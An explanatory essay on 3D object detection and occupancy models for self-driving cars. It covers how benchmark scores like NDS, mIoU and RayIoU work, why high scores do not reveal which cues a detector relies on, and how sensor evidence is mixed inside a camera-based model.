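# Why accurate 3D perception models for driving reveal little about the reasons for their detections

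## What 3D perception models produce, and what counts as a reason for a detection

A 3D perception model is a neural network that turns a vehicle's sensor data into a description of the objects and surfaces around it. In most self-driving systems, the planner uses this description to choose the vehicle's path. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) point out in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that the planner will therefore not brake for a pedestrian the model fails to detect. Engineers usually build these models by supervised learning, in which people draw boxes around the road users in recorded drives and a training procedure adjusts the network until its boxes match. The procedure rewards a correct box regardless of which cues led to it, so a model can detect a pedestrian correctly without anyone knowing which cues it used.

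### The output for one street

For example, a car is driving down a city street with parked cars along both sides. About 18 metres ahead and to the right, a person at the kerb, next to a thin metal post, is starting to walk towards the road. Real scenes are often busier. nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore that much of the research relies on, has an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles at each annotated moment (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019).

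For this street a detector returns a list of 3D boxes. The entry for the person could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Person at the kerb |
|---|---|
| Class | pedestrian |
| Confidence | 0.83 |
| Centre | 18.2 m ahead, 3.4 m to the right, 0.9 m above the road |
| Size | 0.7 m long, 0.7 m wide, 1.7 m high |
| Heading | 90° to the left of the vehicle's own |
| Velocity | 1.1 m/s to the left, 0 m/s forwards |

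Some detectors add an attribute, such as sitting or standing. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), which works from camera video, produces boxes with these same fields for 12 classes, up to 150 m ahead of the vehicle and 108 m to either side. A detector can report only the classes on its fixed list. Deniz and Koçyiğit mention that nuScenes leaves police vehicles out of its classes, so a system that puts a visually correct box on one is penalized.

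Boxes also discard shape, such as the arm that can stick out of a construction vehicle's main body. Some objects, such as rubbish bins on the street, often get no label. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gave these as reasons to predict an occupancy map instead, which divides the space around the vehicle into voxels, the cells of a 3D grid. The *Occ3D* labels mark each voxel as free, occupied or unobserved, and give each occupied voxel a class, with "general object" for things outside the named classes. The nuScenes version has 200 × 200 × 16 voxels with sides of 0.4 m, or 640,000 in all, and *LegoOcc++* (2026) still uses that grid. *Foundation4D* uses 7.2 million voxels with sides of 0.2 m.

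On such a map the person at the kerb is a short column of filled voxels with the label "pedestrian", and the post is a thinner column beside it. The person's box has the volume of about 13 of the coarser voxels or 100 of the finer ones. *Foundation4D* computes the probability that each voxel is occupied and assigns the highest-scoring class to every voxel whose probability passes a threshold.

### The sensors

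The nuScenes cars carry six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. Each camera takes 12 pictures a second at 1600 × 900 pixels. The LiDAR, a spinning laser scanner with 32 beams, turns 20 times a second and returns up to 1.4 million 3D points a second, accurate to about 2 cm. One picture from each camera and one turn of the LiDAR together give about 8.6 million pixels and up to 70,000 laser points, while the entry for the person consists of a class label and ten numbers.

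Cameras record colour, edges and texture, which help to tell a pedestrian from a post, but they don't measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance well but captures appearance poorly, and its points quickly become sparser with distance. Caesar and colleagues found up to 12,000 points on an annotated object 3 m away and no more than 100 on one at 80 m. Radar measures speed directly and reaches further, but its returns are fewer and less precise. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how rain, fog and dust scatter the laser light, while darkness and glare degrade camera images.

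Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo (2024) described a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars that covers distances up to 500 m. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with it. A Waymo vice president called LiDAR and radar "an additional safety net" in an interview with Fortune (2025), which contrasted this with Tesla's reliance on cameras alone. The choice of sensors limits the possible reasons for a detection. A car with only cameras has no laser measurement of distance to base a box on, so the network has to infer how far away the person is.

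### The main families of model

All of these models compute features, which are lists of numbers attached to a place, an image patch or a candidate object. Each list may have 256 entries or more. Training determines what the entries respond to, and no engineer assigns them meanings. Each layer computes new features from earlier ones, and the last part of the model, the head, converts them into boxes or voxel labels.

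LiDAR detectors start from a cloud of irregularly spaced points, and most impose a grid on it. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual steps. An encoder groups the points into voxels or into pillars, which are vertical columns. A backbone then extracts features at several levels, a neck merges them, and a head outputs the boxes and class probabilities. Voxels preserve height but need more computation. In a pillar detector, a small network condenses the points in each column into one list of features, and the columns together form a top-down image that ordinary 2D image layers can process. *GeoPillars* (2026), a pillar detector, credits this design to PointPillars. Another influential detector, CenterPoint, marks where on the top-down map an object's centre probably lies and predicts the object's size, heading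 and velocity from the features there. Its pillar version uses 0.2 m cells on nuScenes, so a person's whole box comes from the features at about one cell, though those features also carry information from the surroundings.

Many camera models build the same kind of top-down grid, known as a bird's-eye view (BEV), but must estimate the distance that images lack. One method, which Gong and colleagues trace through a model called LSS, estimates how likely each distance is for every pixel and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions. If the network puts 70% of the weight for a person's pixels at 18 m and 30% at 25 m, the person's features appear at both distances. Small errors in depth can therefore cause large mismatches between the image and 3D space, a weakness that *LiteFusion* (2025) stresses. The opposite method starts with the grid, projecting points in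 each cell into the camera images and collecting the features there. *Foundation4D* does this for its occupancy output, with four points at different heights in every cell.

The model collects features using attention, which takes a weighted average of them with weights computed anew for each input. A large weight on a patch of the person's coat means that the patch contributed heavily to one such average. The model takes many of these averages in succession, so the weights in any one of them show only a small part of the computation.

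Query-based detectors use attention to produce the boxes themselves. An object query is a list of numbers that starts from a learned position in space and ends as one candidate box. *Foundation4D* has 900 queries and refines them in six rounds. In each round, the queries exchange information, and each takes in image features from points around its position. During training, a matching procedure pairs each annotated object with exactly one query, and the unmatched queries are trained to predict background. For the person at the kerb, one query should become the box. Several neighbouring queries may have taken in pixels from the same coat and still be classified as background, partly because of the information the queries exchanged.

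Fusion models combine cameras with LiDAR because the two sensors have different weaknesses. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that depth is ambiguous in images, while LiDAR points are sparse and carry little information about appearance. *DGFusion* (2025) attributes the best recent results to methods that merge the two in a shared bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. The merged grid cells hold features from both sensors, and the final box does not show whether the camera or the LiDAR data was decisive.

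Deniz and Koçyiğit combined LiDAR and camera data in a more transparent way. They left a trained LiDAR detector unchanged and added a fixed rule, the "camera witness". For each box, the rule checks whether a separate image model has found an object of the same class in the same place, and lowers the box's confidence if it hasn't. An engineer can therefore trace a lowered confidence to a missing match in the image, but the rule doesn't explain why the LiDAR network produced the box.

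Occupancy networks developed from the grid maps used by mobile robots, in which each cell holds the probability of an obstacle. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a surge of research after 2022, the year Tesla presented a camera-only occupancy network. An occupancy network's early stages resemble those of a detector. Some networks then keep features for every voxel, while others, such as *Foundation4D*, keep a BEV grid and add height only at the output to save memory.

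Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of voxels by hand, so the labels are also computed. Tian and colleagues combine laser points from many moments, fill holes in surfaces, and trace rays from the sensors to mark what the sensors could not have observed. *LegoOcc++* uses no occupancy labels on the nuScenes grid. It learns shape by rendering the scene across neighbouring frames and takes the classes from an image segmentation model.

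### Three questions in "why did it detect this?"

Suppose an engineer reviews the drive and asks why the model reported a pedestrian at the kerb. The engineer could mean any of three things.

The question may be which pixels or laser points in the input the box depended on. Those on the person's body are the likely candidates, but the post might also have contributed if pedestrians in the training data often stood near posts, and so might the parked cars or an earlier frame of the video. Florez-Zela (2026) writes in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* that "a bounding box carries no account of which image evidence produced it," and adds that a safety case needs this information. The confidence of 0.83 does not provide it either, because it measures only the strength of the response.

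Or the engineer may want to know which internal variable the network used to tell the person from the post. *TriBand-BEV* (2026), a LiDAR detector that divides the scene into three horizontal bands, reports that pedestrians often appear in all three bands and short posts typically in one. Height is a good candidate, because that information is available to the network. But the network may not have used it, since the number of points, their reflectance or the width of the cluster could have separated the two objects just as well. To find out, someone would have to change the suspected variable inside the network, leave the rest alone and see whether the box disappears.

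The third meaning concerns what the model would do if the scene changed, such as whether it would still draw the box if the post were gone, if a parked car hid the person's legs, or if the person were only a picture. Deniz and Koçyiğit encountered the last case with SAM3, a segmentation model that marks whatever a text prompt names. When prompted with "person", it also marked the figures on advertising billboards, and they had to change the prompt to "pedestrian" to get actual road users. A correct mask on a real person would not have shown that the model also marks pictures of people.

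These questions overlap, but answering one may not answer the others. Suppose two detectors both depend on the same sixty laser points on the person's body, but one uses the height of the cluster and the other uses the number of points. They give the same result for the adult at the kerb, and the question about inputs has the same answer for both. Yet they may give different results for a small child close to the car, who returns many points from a low height. Experiments with altered scenes could reveal the difference, but only if they included a case like this child.

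The box and the filled voxels settle none of the three, because they record where the model places a pedestrian, and all the detectors just imagined could produce them. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is even less to examine. Florez-Zela's audit had to exclude every pedestrian the detector failed to find, because the methods it tested start from a detection.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

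Each question can also have a convincing but wrong answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies directly to 3D detectors. A heat map that highlights the person's silhouette is highly plausible, because a human driver would go by the silhouette, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the post.

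They argue that people therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They also rule out testing explanations against human labels. For driving, this excludes scoring a heat map by the share of it that falls inside the annotated box. That score is higher when an explanation matches what the model should have used. It would be lower for a heat map that accurately showed the model using a shortcut, which is a cue that appears with pedestrians in the data but may not elsewhere.

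An explanation can also help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted words would signal a correct output, even though the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of claims that a model is inherently interpretable. Attention was thought to be so until several studies cast doubt on it.

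Explanations can still be tested against the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, someone told that the detector relies on a person's legs should be better at predicting what happens when a car hides them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the test must be able to refute the explanation, which requires comparing such predictions with what the model does under deliberate intervention.

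Even so, there is no single test. The process inside the model is not directly observable, so researchers work with proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes, and the verdicts can vary. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of the tests are easy to state. Let s(x) be the model's score for the full input and R the part that the explanation picks out:

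- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A low value is good, since the selected part by itself sustains the output.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A high value is good, since the output suffers when the selected part is missing.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever it has a clear view of either the legs or the upper body. One explanation marks all of the legs, and another marks half the points on the legs and half of those on the upper body. The sufficiency test favours the first explanation because the legs alone keep the box in place. The comprehensiveness test favours the second because deleting its points spoils both views, whereas deleting the legs leaves the upper body visible and changes little. Both measurements are correct, because sufficiency tests whether the marked evidence was enough and comprehensiveness tests whether the model needed it. Shanklin and colleagues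 conclude that whoever runs a test has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect explanations to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. That is a sensible question for driving, but the measurements need care. Florez-Zela tested heat maps for 600 pedestrians found by a 2D image detector, deleting the most important pixels first and recording how fast the detection faded. A small area under that curve is supposed to indicate a faithful map, but the area correlated strongly (0.76) with how strong the detection was before any deletion. Weakly detected pedestrians seemed to have better explanations mainly because their scores had less far to fall.

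## What the benchmark scores measure and what they leave open

Papers on 3D detection for driving usually report mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) on the nuScenes dataset. Evaluation software computes both by comparing a model's boxes with boxes that people drew. According to Deniz and Koçyiğit, the validation set has 150 scenes with 6,019 annotated moments and roughly 122,000 objects that count toward the scores. Vehicles count up to 50 m from the car, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40 m, and traffic cones and barriers up to 30 m. The software leaves out objects that returned neither a laser point nor a radar signal.

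### How nuScenes scores boxes

A predicted box matches an annotated object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground plane. The software repeats the matching with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. It ignores overlap between the boxes, because sparse laser points often don't show how far an object extends. Suppose the metal post stands 0.6 m from the centre of the pedestrian at the kerb. A detector that centred its pedestrian box on the post would fail at the 0.5 m limit and succeed at the other three.

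For each class and limit, the software then sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list, recording precision (the share of boxes so far that match an object) and recall (the share of objects found so far) at every step. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP averages these areas over the four limits and ten classes. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them would leave mAP unchanged. Doubtful boxes at the end of the list barely lower mAP. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered the minimum confidence in their system from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291, more than twice the number of real objects, and mAP rose by 0.031.

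NDS adds the quality of the matched boxes:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum includes five average errors: position (in metres), size, heading (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attribute. An error above 1 counts as 1. Gaining one point of mAP raises the score as much as cutting any one of these errors by 0.05.

*Foundation4D*, NVIDIA's model from October 2026, reached 60.9 mAP and 66.5 NDS on the validation set with cameras alone, ahead of the other camera-only detectors in its comparison. Those two numbers fix the sum of the five errors, provided that none exceeds 1:

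0.665 = (1/10) × [5 × 0.609 + 5 − sum of errors]

sum of errors = 3.045 + 5 − 6.65 = 1.395

The errors must average about 0.28, but the two scores don't determine any of them individually. All five could be near 0.28, or the position error could be 0.5 m while the other four average 0.22. Published detectors do differ in this way. *MambaFusion* (2026) lists the test-set errors of several LiDAR-camera detectors, and three older ones have almost the same average:

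| Detector | Position | Size | Heading | Velocity | Attribute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.134 | 0.254 |
| UVTR | 0.306 | 0.245 | 0.351 | 0.225 | 0.124 | 0.250 |
| TransFusion | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.359 | 0.288 | 0.127 | 0.255 |

UVTR places its boxes about 4 cm less accurately than MVP, but its velocity error is 28% lower. The lower velocity error could matter a good deal when a pedestrian is just starting to walk.

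Even mAP depends partly on how box geometry is measured. Deniz and Koçyiğit used the same image detections, and so the same image evidence for each object's class, with two sources of box geometry. Boxes that they fitted to raw laser points with simple rules scored 0.298 mAP, while boxes with geometry from a trained LiDAR detector scored 0.413.

Detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras score about ten points higher than *Foundation4D*. MV2DFusion has the best test-set result in the *MambaFusion* comparison, apart from *MambaFusion*'s own entry. It scored 76.7 NDS, or 78.8 when its developers combined several models and ran them on altered copies of the input. *MambaFusion* reports 77.2 for itself, but the NDS formula gives only 76.3 from its mAP and error columns. *GaussianFusion* (2026) reports 77.6 NDS for a version that also uses earlier frames, apparently on the validation set. Newer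 detectors don't always score higher. *SARFusion*, from September 2026, scores 74.4 on the test set. A year earlier, *Height-Fidelity Dense Global Fusion for Multi-modal 3D Object Detection*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues, presented a single model that scored 75.9.

These numbers were also obtained under different conditions. *Foundation4D* processes eight annotated moments at once, half a second apart, so many of its boxes draw on images from later moments, which a car in traffic would not yet have.

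### How the occupancy scores work

For occupancy maps the basic measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of voxels that both the prediction and the labels assign to a class, FP the number that only the prediction assigns to it, and FN the number that only the labels do. If the person at the kerb fills 12 voxels and the network also marks 12, of which 8 are right, the IoU is 8 / (8 + 4 + 4) = 0.5. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes except free space. Many papers also report a plain IoU, which treats all filled voxels as one class.

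The labels are unreliable where the laser never reached, so evaluations on Occ3D-nuScenes commonly count only the voxels that the cameras could observe. *CGOcc* (November 2026) still does this. *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that this practice favours networks that predict thick surfaces.

In their example, a wall one voxel thick stands 10 m away on a grid with 0.4 m voxels. The network fills everything behind the surface it predicts, but the evaluation ignores the voxels behind the real wall. If the network places the wall at 9.6 m, one voxel too near, there is one correct voxel and one false one, so the IoU is 0.5. At 9.2 m there are two false voxels and the IoU is 1/3. But at 10.4 m, one voxel too far, the network has marked the real wall as free and the IoU is 0.

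This lets a network raise its score by predicting the nearest plausible surface and filling the voxels behind it. Suppose the network can't tell from the images whether a wall is at 9.6, 10.0 or 10.4 m, so it makes the same prediction for one wall at each distance. If it predicts a thin wall at 10.0 m, it gets one voxel right, adds one false voxel and misses two, for an IoU of 1/4 over the three cases. If it predicts a filled wall starting at 9.6 m, it gets all three voxels right and adds three false ones, for an IoU of 1/2.

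Networks learn to predict surfaces that are too thick when training, like scoring, ignores unobserved voxels. Liu and colleagues estimate that this inflates mIoU by 5 to 15 points. Training this way raised the mIoU of FB-Occ, the winner of a 2023 occupancy challenge, from 27.9 to 39.1. It also made the predicted road surface thicker and higher, which caused large depth errors.

Their replacement, RayIoU, sends simulated laser rays through the predicted map and the labels. A ray is correct if the first filled voxel it hits has the same class in both and the two distances differ by less than a set limit. RayIoU uses the mIoU formula but counts rays instead of voxels, and it averages the results over limits of 1, 2 and 4 m. A model can't raise its score by filling the space behind a wall, because the ray has already stopped, and an error of one voxel no longer reduces the score to zero. Rays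 also start from earlier and later positions of the car, so the score covers places that the cameras can't see at that moment.

The extra training trick raised FB-Occ's mIoU by 11 points but lowered its RayIoU by about 2, from 35.6 to 33.5. SparseOcc, the network that Liu and colleagues proposed, scores 9 points below FB-Occ on mIoU but half a point above it on RayIoU. The new RayIoU score also misses some errors, since its widest distance limit accepts a pedestrian whose nearest voxel is 3 m out of place.

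The same change can improve some of the three scores and worsen another. In *Easy3D-Labels*, Hayes, Sistu and colleagues (2026) added automatically generated 3D labels to the training of a network called SelfOcc. Its plain IoU fell from 44.1 to 34.5, while its mIoU rose from 10.3 to 14.4 and its RayIoU from 10.9 to 16.4.

Among recent results, *FDR-Occ* (2026) reports the highest mIoU in its comparison on Occ3D-nuScenes, and *AdaOcc* (2026) a high RayIoU on the same data with LiDAR and cameras. The figures below come from different label sets and should not be ranked against each other:

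| Model | Sensors | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDR-Occ* | cameras | Occ3D-nuScenes | 42.2 mIoU |
| *AdaOcc* | LiDAR and cameras | Occ3D-nuScenes | 50.9 RayIoU |
| *GaussianFusion* | LiDAR and cameras | SurroundOcc | 28.7 mIoU |
| *Foundation4D* | cameras | OpenOccupancy | 18.1 mIoU |

All three label sets come from nuScenes drives. OpenOccupancy's voxels are half as wide as Occ3D's, and it also counts hidden regions. Both differences help explain the low score in the last row. Averages also hide large differences by distance. On NVIDIA's own test clips, *Foundation4D*'s IoU for people was 8.3% up to 50 m ahead and 0.8% between 50 and 100 m.

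### Scores weighted by safety

A predicted box 2 m too near and one 2 m too far have the same position error on nuScenes, although the second is more dangerous. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates detectors with a score that treats the two errors differently. The score for each matched box is the product of two factors. The first is the share of the object's outline, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers. The second compares the box with the object on the distances to the nearest point and the two outer visible corners, and equals 1 if the box puts none of them too far away.

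If a truck's nearest parts are 20 m away, a box that covers its whole outline and starts at 18 m gets the full score of 1. A box that covers 90% of the outline and puts all three points 10% too far away gets 0.9 × (1/1.1), or about 0.82. Liao and colleagues average these values over boxes and classes, then average the result with NDS to get a score they call NDS-USC.

In simulated driving, the new score, NDS-USC, had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. The camera detector PETR leads PGD, another camera detector, by more than three points on NDS, but the two are almost equal on NDS-USC (64.10 and 64.19). In tests with roadside sensors, adding the roadside LiDAR to the car's own raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 under ordinary matching, but the gain was less than a point when the matching gave more weight to the side of each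 object that faces the car.

The same idea can guide training. Liao and colleagues added a loss that emphasises the near side of objects to SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans a path. Its NDS dropped from 52.4 to 51.5, but its planned paths collided about 30% less often (0.078% against 0.111%). This is good evidence that NDS alone is a poor guide for choosing a detector. Yet the safety score, like NDS, only compares predicted boxes with labelled ones, so a correctly placed pedestrian box gets full marks whether the model relied on the person's legs or on the post.

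### Why no score identifies the computation

The point holds for every score of this kind, and the argument is short:

1. A score depends only on a model's outputs and the labels.
2. Two models can compute different things internally and still produce the same outputs on every test input.
3. So the score cannot show which of the two computations took place.

If two models f and g satisfy f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the test set, they get the same score on any metric computed from their outputs.

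The first premise is true by construction for mAP, NDS, mIoU, RayIoU and NDS-USC. It also applies to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, which compares outputs with labels in much the same way. Some designers also supervise an intermediate step. *SARFusion*, for example, has separate routes for camera data, LiDAR data and the combination, and its training includes a target for which route each object query should take. This target constrains one more output, the choice of route, but leaves open which features lead to that choice.

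In a trivial version of the second premise, an engineer doubles all the numbers that one layer passes on and halves the weights that receive them. The network behaves exactly as before, and its reasons for a detection haven't meaningfully changed. The two detectors imagined earlier are a serious case because their reasons do differ, with one using the height of a point cluster and the other the number of points. They would still score the same on any test set without a case like the small child close to the car.

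In an extreme case, from a 2026 challenge for detection with roadside cameras and LiDAR, Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026) noticed that 44 of the 50 test frames were also in the released training and validation data, with their labels. Their detector, described in *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, had an mAP of 0.85. When they replaced its boxes on those 44 frames with the released labels, the mAP rose to 0.99. They kept this entry off the leaderboard, where it would have looked like an excellent detector even though most of its boxes were copied labels.

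In a milder example from ordinary research, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of computing an occupancy map. One kept features for all 640,000 voxels, while the other discarded most of them early and kept about 5%. Both scored 29.9 RayIoU, with differences of at most 0.2 at any distance limit, so nobody could tell from the overall score which version produced it. Equal scores are still weaker evidence than equal outputs, since the two versions may have made their mistakes in different places.

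Evidence about which cues a detector uses has to come from sources other than its benchmark score, such as its internal features or its response to altered inputs. An accurate detector may still use good cues, and it may be possible to identify them.

Two lines of research suggest that the gap matters in trained networks. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models scored nearly the same on the usual test, but their results varied much more on stress tests, such as those using distorted photographs or images from an unfamiliar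 type of medical camera. The study covered image classifiers, medical imaging models, language models and models of patient records. It did not include 3D detectors for driving, but the mechanism does not depend on the task.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares the insides of small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained to draw the same pictures in the usual way, by gradually adjusting their weights. The outputs were almost identical, but single connections in the evolved networks often controlled a meaningful part of the picture, such as the skull's mouth, while the trained networks spread such parts across many units and mixed them with unrelated ones.

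They call this a fractured entangled representation, and their proposal that large networks may suffer from it too remains a hypothesis. The network in the experiment draws only one picture, while a driving detector trains on hundreds of scenes, and that variety may favour a tidier internal organisation. The experiment does show that a network's output can be correct in every visible detail whether its internal organisation is orderly or tangled.

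### Whether varied test data constrains the inside

One reasonable objection is that a model that scores well on 122,000 objects in two cities must have learned something close to the real structure of the street, because each new scene rules out some wrong computations. For example, a detector that relied on posts would fail wherever pedestrians stand in the open, and nuScenes contains thousands of such pedestrians.

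NVIDIA compared detectors whose backbones, the parts that extract image features, are in the same size class. The detector RayDN scored 49.9 mAP with DINOv3, a generic backbone trained on images but not on 3D geometry. GeoUP, whose backbone had first learned to reconstruct 3D scenes, scored 56.5, and *Foundation4D* scored 60.9. These results seem to suggest that knowledge of geometry raises the score. If it does, a high score is some evidence that a model has that knowledge.

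But these detectors also differ in their other parts, the number of frames they use and their training data. NVIDIA's own experiments come closer to a fair test, and they show a smaller benefit from the geometric backbone. In detection, the generic DINOv2 backbone scored 30.1 mAP. The geometric VGGT scored 27.5 with about half as many pixels per image, and 31.7 at a higher resolution than DINOv2's. In occupancy prediction, replacing DINOv2 with VGGT raised mIoU from 11.44 to 11.94, about half the gain from a better method of moving image features into the top-down grid. VGGT contains a DINOv2 encoder, so these experiments compare a generic backbone with the same kind of backbone plus geometric training.

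Detection also improved, from 40.9 to 42.1 mAP, when the network was trained jointly on depth and occupancy. NVIDIA suggests that the extra tasks ground the shared features in 3D structure. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only scores, and additional labels can help a network in other ways. Even if the features contain good depth information, the higher score doesn't show that the box around a particular pedestrian depends on it.

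Varied data rules out computations that fail often, but it does little to rule out those that fail rarely. Suppose a detector relies on a shortcut that misses one pedestrian in 500. Its recall for pedestrians drops by 0.2 percentage points, and its average precision for the class drops by about as much. Averaged over ten classes, that lowers mAP by roughly 0.02 points. NDS gives mAP half the weight, so it falls by about 0.01 points. Papers report NDS to one decimal place, so a loss this small would usually not show.

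Tests that change the input are more informative about what a detector relies on. Wang and colleagues list results for several LiDAR-camera detectors with all six cameras working and with only the front one. MVX-Net fell from 61.0 to 17.5 mAP when only the front camera worked, while PointAugmenting fell from 46.9 to 31.6, so their ranking reversed. The normal scores did not show that MVX-Net depended much more on the other five cameras.

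The balance between sensors can also vary from object to object. In fusion models, learned weights set how much each sensor counts at a given place. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, describe these weights as "neither characterized nor auditable." They recorded which sensors detected each of 400,000 labelled objects in three datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of the traffic cones and 2.9% of the trucks, a difference that disappears when a benchmark averages over classes.

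## How sensor evidence is mixed on its way to a box or a voxel

A 3D box consists of about a dozen values, but it can depend on almost everything the sensors recorded over several seconds. Following the sensor data about the person at the kerb through *Foundation4D* shows where the mixing happens. The developers specified some steps exactly, such as the geometry that links a 3D point to a pixel, and training determined the rest. An engineer can record the specified steps for any detection.

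### From pixels to tokens

Each of the six cameras supplies one picture per time step, which is resized to 1036 × 1036 pixels. The image encoder, DINOv2, divides the picture into 74 × 74 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of 1,024 numbers. If the person takes up an area 42 pixels wide and 112 pixels high, they cover about 3 × 8 = 24 of the 5,476 patches.

Each token has a known position in the picture, but it contains information about more than its own patch. DINOv2's attention layers mix information between patches, so the token at the person's knee may already contain information about the post. At this stage, everything in the token still comes from one picture taken at one moment.

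To save computation, the model then blends neighbouring tokens until each picture has a grid of only 37 × 37. Each token now covers 28 × 28 pixels, and the person takes up about six of them. With six cameras and eight time steps, the next stage receives

37 × 37 × 6 × 8 = 65,712 patch tokens.

Every picture also has six extra tokens for the camera's position, the car's motion and general context, which brings the total to 66,000.

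### Mixing across cameras and time

*Foundation4D* adapts the design of VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from pictures. Some of VGGT's layers apply attention between all the tokens of all the pictures. With 66,000 tokens, each of those layers would compare about 4.4 billion pairs. *Foundation4D* compares fewer pairs because each of its 16 layers applies attention within each picture, and then either across the six cameras at one time step or across the time steps of one camera. These two kinds of layer alternate.

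Two layers are enough for information from any patch to reach any token. Take a token on the person's coat, in the front camera's picture at the fifth time step:

1. In a layer that connects the cameras, the token can take in information from its own picture and from the other five pictures of that moment.
2. In the next layer, which connects the time steps, it can take in information from the front camera's other seven pictures. Their tokens have already absorbed information from the other cameras, so the coat token can now depend on all 48 pictures.

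The other 14 layers repeat the process. By the end, the person's box can depend on any of the 65,712 patch tokens, and only about one in 11,000 of them shows the person at the current moment. NVIDIA ran the detector with 32 time steps, or 262,848 patch tokens, on its own benchmark.

These counts are upper limits, since a box may depend on only a small part of what it could use. NVIDIA varied the number of time steps given to a fixed, trained model, and the mAP rose from 37.0 with two steps to 47.0 with 32, which cover about two seconds. On average, the boxes do rely on pictures from other moments, but the experiment doesn't show which boxes do or which pictures they rely on.

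Far less mixing also seems to occur than the architecture allows. Wang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found in *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* that VGGT's large attention weights are concentrated on a few pairs of patches, mostly ones that show the same physical point in different pictures. Their faster version, which skips most of the other pairs, performed about as well. Removing a single middle layer sharply reduced performance, while the early and late layers mattered much less. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) describes the same progression, from diffuse attention in the early layers to precise matches between pictures in the middle ones.

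Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, went further by switching off the attention heads (parallel units within a layer) that best matched points between two views of a rendered object. Switching off four heads in one middle layer of VGGT badly damaged its estimate of how the cameras were placed. Interventions in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the matches for geometry, although the researchers caution that the same heads may also have other functions.

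But the researchers also found that some early layers matched things that merely looked alike, such as one chair leg with a different chair leg. And when they covered parts of an object in one picture with white patches, about half of the heads that had matched the covered points still matched them, because the network was filling in features for the hidden parts. If a parked car hid the person's legs from one camera, a similar network might fill in features for the legs based on patterns learned in training.

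These findings concern where things are, but a detector must also decide what they are. An attention head that matches the person's shoulder across two images could be passing on information about the shoulder's distance, the coat's appearance, or both. *Foundation4D* also splits up the attention that these studies examined, so functions may be distributed differently across its layers.

### From 900 queries to one box

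After the 16 layers, the model uses a feature pyramid, a set of feature grids at several resolutions, to combine the mixed tokens with the finer ones it kept from the encoder. It enlarges the coarse grid and adds it to the fine one, number by number. A sum of 5 could be 4 + 1 or 1 + 4, so the result no longer shows how much came from the picture alone and how much from the other cameras and moments.

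The detection part follows a design by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DETR3D*. Its object queries look up image features directly, without a distance estimate for every pixel. Each of the 900 queries starts with only its learned 3D reference point. In each of the six rounds, it chooses several 3D points around this position, and the model projects them into the pictures. For a simple camera the projection is

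u = f · x/z + u₀ and v = f · y/z + v₀

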